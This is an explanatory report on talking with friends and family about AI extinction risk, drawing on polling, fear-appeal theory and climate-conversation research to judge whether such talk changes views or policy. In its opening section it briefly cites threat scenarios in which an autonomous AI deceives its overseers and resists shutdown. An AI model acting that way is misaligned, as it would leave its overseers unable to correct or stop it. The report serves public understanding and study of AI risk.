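# Talking with friends and family about AI risk as an individual action

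## What it means to treat conversation as an action against AI risk

Talking with friends and family about AI risk is one action that AI safety organizations suggest to people who worry about AI but do not work on it. In this report, "AI risk" means the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term does not cover other harms, such as lost jobs or fraud with faked video.

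*How to discuss AI Risks*, an undated guide from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, summarizes the core worry in two claims: many experts expect AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans soon, and there is a good chance that people will be unable to control them. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from the news site Axios, adds some ways AI could cause disaster. People could use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. A sufficiently autonomous system could deceive its overseers and resist being shut down, or AI could start improving AI faster than anyone can follow.

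Informed people disagree about how likely any of this is. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is a less specific outcome than extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award in computing with Hinton, has dismissed fears of an AI takeover. These are personal judgments about something that has never happened, so there is no record to check them against.

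### Who recommends talking, and what they promise

The Center for AI Safety says that the more public debate moves toward open discussion of advanced AI, the better the chance of getting through the transition safely. The campaign group ControlAI publishes a guide, *Talking to friends and the public*, and lists it on its page for supporters beside tools for writing to senators and members of parliament. PauseAI's *Take action*, a list for volunteers who want governments to halt the most advanced AI development, includes talking to people among many other actions. PauseAI instructs volunteers to answer people's questions "and get them to act". The Future of Life Institute asks visitors to its campaign page, *Protect what's human*, to tell family and friends about the urgent need for action.

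PauseAI is the clearest example of how conversation is supposed to reduce AI risk. Its stated aim is to convince governments to step in, partly by informing the public. Noah C. Wilson goes further, arguing on the effective altruism movement's discussion forum that only a massive mainstream movement could force governments to act. He also reports that he found it strikingly hard to persuade the average person, including friends and family.

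The Center for AI Safety and ControlAI are advocacy groups, so they can be expected to encourage supporters to talk about AI risk. Neither group's guide cites a study showing that these conversations change minds or policy. The Center's promise is also about public debate as a whole, which leaves open how much one person adds to it.

### Efficacy and fear

Researchers who study health campaigns split the feeling of "I can do something about this" into two beliefs. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out an action. Response efficacy is the belief that the action would reduce the threat. The Communication Initiative, a network for people who run development and health campaigns, summarizes these as the questions "Can I do it?" and "Does it work?" A person can easily hold either belief without the other. For example, a talkative person may bring up AI at every family meal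 and privately think it pointless.

Both are beliefs that can be mistaken. A campaign can raise its supporters' response efficacy even if the action does no good, so the confidence of people who talk about AI risk is no evidence that talking works.

The distinction matters because of what fear does when either belief is missing. Witte (1992), in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, set out the extended parallel process model to explain an awkward pattern in the research. In many studies, more frightening messages persuaded more people. In others they backfired, and the existing theories could not say why. The model describes two judgments, one after the other:

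1. People first judge the threat: how bad it would be, and how likely it is to reach them. If they judge it small, they stop there and pay no attention to the recommended action.
2. If they judge the threat large, they become afraid and weigh the action. When they believe that they can do it and that it works, they control the danger by acting. When they doubt either, they control their fear instead.

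Controlling fear can look like calm or boredom from outside. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a summary from a US university consortium, describes it as emotional distance from the risk, or denial of it. The Communication Initiative gives the example of an anti-smoking message that contains only a threat. It will probably work on non-smokers and fail on smokers, likely because non-smokers already know how to stay safe, while smokers have to do something hard that the message doesn't help them with.

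*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) shows that Witte had health and environmental dangers in mind, so applying the model to AI is an extrapolation. If anything, AI risk looks like a harder case. Smokers can protect their own lungs by quitting, but whatever a listener does about human extinction will help only if many other people, and eventually governments or companies, also act. Response efficacy is therefore low from the start. A speaker who describes the end of humanity and then changes the subject has presented a very large threat and no action, a combination that the model predicts will make people avoid the topic. The Center for AI Safety similarly warns its readers that people will feel hopeless if they are offered no source of hope.

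Some evidence suggests that many Americans are already in this position. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who brought up the film *Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His remark shows low self-efficacy, though he is only one voter. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, while a majority expected that someone would build superhuman AI anyway. People can hold both views without despairing, because expecting an outcome doesn't mean thinking it certain. But someone who thinks the outcome is settled probably has little reason to spend an evening arguing about it.

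Conversation is unusual in this scheme because it conveys the frightening message and is often also the action the speaker recommends. If the speaker can only suggest warning someone else, the listener can reasonably ask what that second conversation would achieve.

### What Americans think

Nearly everyone a speaker talks to in the United States will already have feelings about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The share who were mainly concerned was 37% in 2021. Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT appeared, and the national figure has barely moved since. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55%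 in 2026. Other polls show more recent declines in public opinion of AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, returning to about its 2023 level. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 30% of Americans felt angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024.

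None of this measures belief in AI risk. The Pew question, from *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (Pew Research Center, 2026), is about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", so a respondent who is tired of chatbots or afraid for their job can answer it without thinking about extinction.

The most useful figures on extinction itself from before the autumn are in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), in which the online magazine The Argument presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not name AI as a top issue. Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and named AI,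 so most of those who named it seem to have had other reasons.

People who tell pollsters that the end of humanity is likely may still vote on other issues for several reasons. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Another possible reason, based on Witte's model, is that people push a fear away when they can do nothing about it. Respondents may also say "likely" without meaning much by it. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations. A listener who finds the danger abstract may need it made concrete, but more vivid detail could make matters worse for one who feels helpless.

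### September 2026

The subject became hard to avoid after September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next morning that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, had replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. According to Axios, Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. By September 13 the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as an earlier well-known resignation from OpenAI, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and he also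 published a plan to keep building.

Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults conducted on September 13–15. In the poll, 17% called it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

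The questions behind these figures and The Argument's 27% are too different to show that belief in AI risk more than doubled over the summer. Calling extinction likely is a much stronger statement than calling the risk moderate, and both are stronger than being somewhat concerned about something that could happen. Answers to repeated questions are a better guide, and those changed little. The share of Americans who think AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026). In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, little changed from March. Neither question is about extinction, so belief in that may have shifted more.

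Over a longer period, the change is partly political. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows concern among liberals rising from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Still, in the *Politico* poll, 60% of Donald Trump's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's.

A listener may also worry about a different AI risk than the speaker does. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes an early October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers and 62% worried that it could escape control and endanger humanity's future. Some listeners also distrust the AI leaders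 who warn of extinction. In the *Politico* poll, about half thought these leaders were sincere, but 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

It is less clear whether September closed the gap between belief and priority. The 6% figure predates Coxon's resignation and may be out of date. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) still described a greater role for AI in the midterm elections as hypothetical. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in the 商傳媒 report that AI was not most Americans' top concern and should not be.

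### The chain from a conversation to policy

For talk to reduce AI risk by the route its advocates have in mind, five things have to happen in order:

1. The speaker raises the subject.
2. The listener's view changes.
3. The change lasts.
4. The listener talks to others or acts in turn.
5. Enough such acts affect policy.

Conversations affect policy only if every step in between succeeds, so any estimate of what one person's conversations achieve has to multiply the probabilities of all the steps. For example, convincing ten people does nothing for policy if all ten have forgotten the conversation by the following month.

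The first link depends mostly on the speaker's self-efficacy and on their guesses, which may be wrong, about what the listener already thinks. As for the second, if roughly six in ten Americans already see at least a moderate risk, as the polls suggest, many listeners don't need to be persuaded that the danger exists. A conversation could still change how much it matters to them, or whether they think anything can be done. That may be easier than converting a skeptic, but it is also harder to notice, because the listener agrees with the speaker both before and after.

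At the third link, a single conversation competes with everything the listener hears afterwards, and the news that made AI risk easy to raise in September will not stay on the front page. Witte's model applies at the fourth link, since a frightened listener with no usable action is most likely to drop the subject. Whether talk can spread also depends on this link, because it dies out after a few rounds if each speaker produces on average less than one new speaker.

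The public wants more AI regulation than the law provides. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about eight in ten think it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Yet by early October 2026, the 商傳媒 report noted, Congress had passed no AI regulation, and several large developers had accepted only voluntary principles with no stated penalty for ignoring them. One could conclude that if majorities this large do not persuade Congress to act, a few more worried friends will not either. Another interpretation is that legislators respond to the issues voters rank highly, and few voters had ranked AI highly. In that case, a conversation that leads one already worried person to contact a representative is worth more than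 one that adds another person to the 63%.

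## Whether talking raises concern: the evidence from climate change

Most of the evidence that everyday conversation changes people's views of a global threat comes from research on climate change. Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science*, concluded that talking with friends and family starts a feedback loop in which people who talk about global warming learn facts that make them worry more, and people who know those facts go on to talk more. If conversations about AI risk worked the same way, one could lead to others with no further effort from the person who started it.

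### The 2015 survey

Goldberg and colleagues ran a panel study, surveying the same people twice. A nationally representative sample of 1,263 US adults answered the first survey between February 27 and March 10, 2015, and 905 of them (72%) answered the second about seven months later. The researchers kept all 1,263 in the analysis and used a statistical method to account for the missing answers.

Both waves used the same questions. The question about discussion was "How often do you discuss global warming with your family and friends?", with four possible answers from "never" to "often". The question about perceived scientific agreement was "what percentage of climate scientists think that human-caused global warming is happening?" Other questions covered whether global warming is happening, whether humans or nature mostly cause it, and how worried the respondent was, on a four-point scale.

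Goldberg puts the true level of agreement among climate scientists at 97%. Respondents in the same panel guessed much lower, averaging 65% in the first wave and 67% in the second (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2018, *Perceptions of scientific consensus predict later beliefs about the reality of climate*).

### How a cross-lagged panel model works

Suppose that people who talk about global warming also give higher estimates of scientific agreement. That correlation alone doesn't reveal whether talk raised the estimates, the estimates led to talk, or something else produced both. A cross-lagged panel model tries to separate the first two possibilities by using the order of the answers:

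1. Put all the answers on a common scale, on which 1 means one standard deviation above the average. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread.)
2. Predict each person's second estimate of scientific agreement from their first estimate.
3. Add how often they discussed global warming in the first wave, and see how much that changes the prediction.
4. Do the same in the other direction, predicting later discussion from earlier discussion and earlier perceived agreement.

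With S for perceived scientific agreement, D for discussion and a small number for the wave, the two equations are:

S₂ = p·S₁ + c·D₁ + error

D₂ = q·D₁ + b·S₁ + error

The coefficients p and q measure persistence, or how far a person's first answer predicts their later answer to the same question. The coefficients of interest are the cross-lagged ones, c and b, which measure how far the first answer to one question predicts the later answer to the other. For example, if two people both guessed 60% in March and the one who talked more that month tends to guess higher in October, c is positive. All four coefficients are standardized (β), so each gives the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation change in the predictor.

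### What Goldberg and colleagues found

Discussion in the first wave predicted higher perceived agreement in the second (β = 0.080, 95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.131). Perceived agreement also predicted later discussion (β = 0.100, 95% confidence interval 0.042 to 0.156). Neither interval includes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either result.

Both effects are small. Guesses about scientific agreement had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, so a β of 0.080 is just under two points. In *Want to do something about global warming*, a Los Angeles Times interview about the study, Goldberg said that moving up one step, such as from "rarely" to "occasionally", predicted a rise of two to three points, which he called "a modest effect".

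The effect on worry is smaller still. Goldberg and colleagues estimated that discussion raises worry indirectly, by raising perceived scientific agreement, with an effect of β = 0.018. The standard deviation of a four-point scale cannot exceed 1.5, so this is less than 0.03 points. The indirect effects on believing that global warming is happening (0.015) and that humans cause it (0.025) were similar. Increases in discussion were also directly associated with increases in worry, but not with increases in either belief. Belief therefore seems to have depended on what people learned about scientists' views, and AI risk has no comparable expert consensus for people to pass on in conversation.

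The paper also reports that these indirect effects were significantly stronger than those running the other way, from perceived agreement through discussion, and cites this as a reason to encourage people to talk. That comparison looks unreliable because the significance tests rest on published intervals that seem too narrow. The reported interval for worry is 0.013 to 0.023, but the first step in the calculation could be anywhere from 0.029 to 0.131. Even if the second step were known exactly, that uncertainty would widen the interval to roughly 0.006 to 0.030.

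### How strong the loop is

Multiplying the two cross-lagged coefficients gives the strength of one full loop (0.080 × 0.100 = 0.008). If someone starts to talk more about global warming, the loop adds further talk equal to less than 1% of that increase. Each of the two steps takes one interval between waves, so the full loop takes about 14 months.

This understates the long-run effect, because people partly keep the views and habits they have picked up. Suppose that a person starts to talk one standard deviation more than before and keeps it up. Their perceived agreement rises by c in the first interval, keeps a share p of that rise in the next interval and gains c again, and so on. It eventually settles at c ÷ (1 − p) above its starting level. The loop also adds to the talking itself, because higher perceived agreement leads to more discussion. In the long run it multiplies any lasting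 increase in discussion by

1 ÷ (1 − b·c ÷ ((1 − p)(1 − q))).

The table combines Goldberg and colleagues' estimated coefficients with a range of assumed values for persistence, and it assumes that p and q are equal.

| Assumed persistence (p = q) | Long-run rise in perceived agreement if discussion stays one standard deviation higher | Extra discussion the loop adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 points | 0.8% |
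| 0.5 | 3.7 points | 3.3% |
| 0.6 | 4.7 points | 5.3% |
| 0.7 | 6.2 points | 9.8% |
| 0.8 | 9.3 points | 25% |
| 0.9 | 18.7 points | 400% |

For most of this range, the loop has little effect. At a persistence of 0.6, a person who keeps talking more ends up with a noticeably higher estimate of scientific agreement, but almost all of the increase comes from the continued talking, and the loop adds only about 5% to the amount of talk. The loop would become self-sustaining only if persistence exceeded about 0.91. The larger effects also develop slowly. At a persistence of 0.8, perceived agreement takes about six years to make 90% of its eventual rise, and the study lasted only seven months, so it is weak evidence for a projection that long.

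So even if every coefficient is causal, the term "feedback loop" overstates the estimated effects. People who want to spread concern this way would have to keep starting conversations.

### Whether the talking caused the change

Goldberg and colleagues argue that their model shows change because it controls for each person's earlier answer to the same question. Many statisticians doubt that this control is enough. Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) showed in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* that when people differ in lasting, trait-like ways, the model can give wrong answers about whether one thing influences another, which influence is stronger, and whether an influence is positive or negative.

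An invented case gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose that talking has no effect at all on perceived agreement, and perceived agreement has none on talking. Suppose too that 60% of the variation in each answer comes from lasting differences between people and the rest is random noise. Finally, let the two answers correlate at 0.2, perhaps because people who follow science news both talk more about the climate and know more about what scientists think. The model then gives

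c = (0.20 − 0.60 × 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20²) = 0.083,

and by symmetry b is 0.083 as well. Goldberg and colleagues found 0.080 and 0.100.

The false effect appears because one answer is an imperfect guide to what a person usually thinks. How often they talk provides more information about their usual view, so it shows up in the model as an influence. The assumed 60% is not extreme. Kühner and Zacher (2026), in *Climate change knowledge is associated with greater worry but less anxiety about*, surveyed 1,152 German adults up to four times and found that stable differences between people made up 53% and 69% of the variation in two tests of climate knowledge, and 87% of the variation in worry about climate change. Coefficients of the published size could easily appear without a loop, though this doesn't prove that there is none.

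Hamaker and colleagues proposed a model that gives each person their own stable level on both measures. It tests whether someone who talks more than is usual *for them* later perceives more agreement than is usual for them. That is much closer to what a person deciding whether to talk wants to know. The model can't be fitted to the 2015 panel, which has only two waves. Two measures at two waves provide ten variances and covariances, too few to estimate the model's 13 unknowns. Three waves provide just enough information.

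The choice of model also affects the loop calculation, because apparent persistence may partly reflect stable differences between people. *A better cross-lagged panel model, from Hamaker et al. (2015)* (2017), a statistics tutorial, fits both models to surveys of children's reading and antisocial behavior. Between the second and third waves, the persistence of antisocial behavior is 0.58 in the old model and 0.37 in the new one, while the persistence of reading is 0.78 in the old model and 0.63 in the new one. A similar drop for climate attitudes would move the loop up the table, toward the rows where it has almost no effect.

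Some researchers defend the older model. As Hamaker (2023) describes in *The within-between dispute in cross-lagged panel research*, they point out that many psychological theories are about lasting differences between people, which the newer models leave out when they estimate one variable's effect on another. Lucas (2023) argues against the older model in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*. Hamaker concludes that researchers need to look beyond the question of how to model correlational data.

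Three of the four researchers behind the 2019 paper had already made a similar point. Van der Linden and colleagues were responding to a study of 356 students in New Zealand that found no strong influence of perceived agreement on later personal belief. In the 2015 panel, they did find such an influence (β = 0.24), along with a smaller effect of personal belief on later perceived agreement (β = 0.16). But they wrote that experiments give much stronger evidence about the direction of cause because they randomly assign who receives the message. They also noted that answers given in the same survey correlated more strongly than answers given months apart, which could mean that the survey method affected both answers, and they called for field experiments.

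### Pope Francis

In June 2015, between the two waves, Pope Francis published an encyclical on the environment, and he later gave speeches on climate change in the United States. The panel was a way of measuring his influence. George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *The Francis Effect* (2015) reports that Americans, especially Catholics, became more engaged and concerned over those months, and attributes part of the change to him. According to Religion News Service's *Pope moves needle on global warming a little* (2015), the share of American Catholics who were certain that global warming is happening rose from 31% to 44%.

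The cross-lagged coefficients depend on differences between people, so an event could distort them if it had more effect on people who already discussed global warming, but not if it affected everyone equally. Someone who discussed global warming in March was probably more likely to read about the encyclical in June, and could have learned about scientific agreement from the news coverage. In the model, that learning would appear as an effect of their conversations. The unusual coverage may also have made conversations more informative than in an ordinary year, in which case the effect is real but would not repeat.

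### The missing listeners

For someone deciding whether to bring up AI risk, the study's larger limitation is that it followed individuals rather than pairs of people who talk to each other. A respondent who "often" discusses global warming may be the one who raises it, the one who hears about it, or the one who argues that it is a hoax. The survey had no questions about the other people in these conversations, so it could not measure whether they changed their minds.

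Goldberg and colleagues nevertheless suggest that encouraging engaged people to talk to less engaged friends and relatives could be effective. They reason that friends and family are among the most trusted sources of information on climate change, and that people may accept a message from someone close to them that they would ignore from a stranger. This is plausible, but the panel did not test who makes a good messenger. The results would fit equally well if people persuade themselves by talking, in which case conversations would do more to strengthen speakers' commitment than to increase the number of people concerned.

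### Later tests

Chan, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *The bidirectional relationship between interpersonal climate change discussion and climate change anxiety*, found a similar loop in the United States and China. People who discussed climate change more were later more anxious about it, and anxious people later discussed it more. This extends the pattern to a second country, but these were again two-wave studies with cross-lagged models, so they share the weaknesses of the 2019 paper. The result is also less welcome to anyone promoting conversation, because discussion predicted later distress.

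The German study can better distinguish differences between people from changes within the same person. Kühner and Zacher found that people who knew more about climate change worried more than people who knew less. But when the same person scored higher than usual on a knowledge test, they also worried more than usual for only one of the two tests, and that correlation was only 0.04. The study compared answers from the same occasion and did not ask about conversations, so it bears only on the step from knowing to worrying. Its tests also covered the science of climate change, not the level of agreement among scientists. Still, we would expect this result if the link between knowledge and worry mostly reflected lasting differences between people.

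*Breaking the climate silence* (Orr, Borth and colleagues, 2025) found that worry, social norms, perceived scientific agreement and hearing about global warming in the media all predict how often people discuss it. These are also survey correlations, but the half of the loop that runs from concern to conversation needs less proof, because it is unsurprising that people talk about what worries them.

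Only a few studies have measured how such conversations affect the listener. For *Disagreement Among Friends*, McGrath (2025) recruited eight pairs of friends or relatives, each with one climate advocate and one skeptic. Each week for four weeks, both partners read a chapter-length excerpt from a popular book on climate change, then met by video for 30 to 90 minutes, using a written guide to set a shared goal and question each other. Answers to four of the six attitude questions shifted by a statistically significant amount, because skeptics moved toward their partners' views. The largest shift, on how high a priority climate change should be for the president and Congress, was still present three months later. Willingness to change one's own lifestyle did not shift significantly.

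That is encouraging for AI risk, where many people already see a danger but few rank it highly. But 16 people is a tiny sample, and there was no control group. The skeptics had agreed to take part, were paid, and read the book as well as talking about it. People who give extreme answers also tend to give milder ones when asked again, and that alone would move skeptics in the observed direction. According to the Institute for Policy Research's *Can Conversations with Friends Bridge the Partisan Divide on Climate Change*, McGrath began the project after noticing that no research supported telling students to talk to skeptical relatives over the holidays.

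Other experiments come closer to a real test because they change what people hear. In *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), research assistants held brief scripted conversations on the doorsteps of 158 US residents and found that a message about scientific agreement changed beliefs. But the speakers were strangers, so the experiment leaves out the trust that is supposed to set friends and family apart. An experiment with schoolchildren and their parents does include that trust. McGrath cites a meta-analysis of 76 experiments, which found that one-off messages in general had limited effects on climate attitudes and that support for policy was harder to shift than belief. A casual remark from a friend may do better than a leaflet, but the default expectation should be a small effect.

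### How often Americans discuss global warming

*Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest Yale and George Mason survey, of 1,068 adults in April 2026. In it, 31% of Americans said they discuss global warming with family and friends "occasionally" (27%) or "often" (4%), while 34% said "rarely" and 35% said "never". The gap between talkers and non-talkers was the widest since spring 2016. The share who talk at least occasionally was 37% both in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times interview, and in December 2022, according to the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication (2023).

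A strong feedback loop should have pushed these numbers up. In 2026, 66% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about global warming, yet conversation about it had become rarer. Less news coverage probably explains part of the fall. The share of Americans who hear about global warming in the media at least once a month dropped from a peak of 57% to 39%, and the share who hear people they know talk about it dropped from 25% to 17%. The loop may still have slowed the decline, but it was too weak to keep people talking as coverage fell. Worried people may also have kept quiet because of pluralistic ignorance, a shared error about how common a view is.

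AI risk had its own burst of coverage in September 2026, and conversations about it may fade in the same way. But someone who raises a subject stands out more when few others do. A third of Americans say they never hear anyone they know talk about global warming, so a friend who brings it up may be the only person in their lives who does.

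## Whether the climate findings apply to AI

The loop that Goldberg and colleagues described needs certain conditions, including a fact that a friend can pass on in one sentence, such as that climate scientists agree. AI risk has no equally simple fact. It also differs from climate change in several other ways, some of which make conversation more promising.

### What AI researchers agree on

The closest substitute for the 97% figure in climate science is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Depending on the wording of the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment above 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites the results for one wording, a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The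 mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high estimates.

The climate figure is the share of scientists who accept that something is already happening, whereas each AI researcher was guessing the probability of a future event. A speaker can accurately say that close to half of the AI researchers surveyed saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but a listener can point out that the rest did not.

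In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. They also point out that the organization behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk. In June and July 2024, their own team at University College London invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take a survey, and analyzed 4,260 responses. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs.

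These results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation. The voters in The Argument's poll showed the same gap between belief and priority. The 3% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Other categories covered worries about keeping AI under control or in line with human values (4%) and about very advanced AI or the loss of human agency (3%). Together, these categories and the original 3% cover at most about 10%, because one answer could fall into several. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, agrees that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

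Both surveys have weaknesses. The London survey's response rate was 7.6%, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey because it asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Katja Grace, who led that survey, replied that at least one survey should ask researchers about existential risk. Both surveys predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, so researchers' views may have changed.

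Some of the disagreement is about what AI can become. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert thought the biggest misconception was that catastrophe is impossible, while another wrote that the current approach does not lead to general AI. A friend without technical training is unlikely to settle that question in conversation.

### Telling people what AI experts believe

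Few experiments have tested this. The most direct test is an informal poll, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. In its main round, 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, worse even than a dummy argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

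A reader commenting on the poll suggested a likely explanation. The argument gave 5% as an example of the chance experts put on extinction, but respondents had started with a median of 11% and an average of 24%, so many of them would have found the experts' number reassuring. With climate change, people start out underestimating how much scientists agree, so correcting them raises their estimates instead of lowering them.

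Only about 45 people saw each argument, and AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", so the ranking could easily be wrong. Even if it is, quoting the 5% figure to someone who already fears something worse is likely to calm them down.

Other expert messages might work better. One could cite the share of researchers who see more than a 10% chance, or the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of US voters agreed with the statement's wording in a July 2023 poll, but this doesn't show that learning who signed it would change people's minds. Who delivers the message also matters. The Future of Life Institute found that university AI researchers are among the sources Americans trust for guidance on AI safety, but one in five trust nobody.

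AI is much less promising than climate change on this condition, because a speaker has to explain why the danger might be real. Explaining that takes longer than passing on a number and is easier to get wrong.

### Harm that people can see

Someone who talks about global warming can point to a heat wave, but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, although other harms from AI are easy to see. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) think this lack of experience helps explain why years of extinction warnings produced no mass movement. People remember what they can relate to their own lives, and they judge dangers by the examples that come to mind. Google search interest in "AI extinction" stayed very low, while interest in "AI suicide" jumped after news reports of deaths linked to chatbots. In August 2025, searches for "AI regulation" rose along with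 searches for "AI suicide".

The paper also reports a message test with 1,063 Americans on October 20–21, 2025. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times. Jobs scored highest, children also did very well, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

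The method ranks the messages but doesn't show much about how well any of them works on its own. Some theme has to come last, even if all 18 messages would persuade people. The test also had no control group and didn't measure whether people actually signed petitions or made calls. It used only three messages about extinction, a small sample of the ways to describe it, and the result suits a paper that argues for mobilizing people around everyday harms. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also describe a catastrophe, did moderately well. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to worries about global security at the time, but it could also mean that people respond better when they can picture how the disaster would happen.

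In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs, the most popular theme, but rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that rules prompted by everyday harms, such as safety testing and independent audits, will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They concede that campaigns could get no further than shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots. A conversation that leaves a listener worried about their job may therefore do nothing to reduce AI risk.

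The lack of visible harm makes conversation about extinction less promising, and conversation about AI in general easier.

### Party, time and everyday use

AI's clearest advantage over climate change is that opinion on it is less divided by party. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans, run for the website Clearer Thinking, that asked about 16 possible problems with AI. Political orientation did not predict overall concern. Conservatives were slightly less worried about AI causing inequality and bias, but their concern about the other 14 problems was no different. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal rules depended largely on whether people thought existing policy went far enough, and less on partisan cues. Its questions included EU regulation, so the result may not apply to the United States.

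People can therefore raise AI with relatives of either party without restarting an old argument. This may not last, since YouGov found a gap opening between liberals and conservatives.

The climate loop is weak, and its larger projected effects take years to build up. That is too slow to matter if the danger from AI falls within the next decade, as Evan Hubinger fears it might. In that case, a conversation would need to lead to action fairly soon. Trippenbach and colleagues add that even highly educated people underestimate exponential growth, which would make warnings of rapid AI progress sound exaggerated. Sudden news can partly make up for the lack of time, as in September 2026, but speakers can't control when it comes.

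AI is easy to bring up because the listener may have used a chatbot that morning. How everyday use affects concern is less clear. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues identified a group they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who use AI heavily and trust it more than average but are acutely worried about their jobs. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who said they knew more about AI were no more or less concerned. The Future of Life Institute scored respondents' knowledge of current AI capabilities and found that those who knew more were more likely to support strong regulation and recognize the risks of advanced AI. The last two surveys measured knowledge differently, and neither can show that learning about AI changes people's views.

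Using AI may also mislead people about its risks. Someone whose chatbot got a recipe wrong may find it hard to believe that a later system could escape human control.

### What a worried listener can do

A person worried about the climate can fly less or insulate the house. These steps are small, but people can start on them the same day without anyone's permission. People worried about AI risk have few similar options, since giving up a chatbot would barely affect the companies that build the most advanced systems. According to Witte's account of fear, this lack of options makes a frightened listener more likely to avoid the subject.

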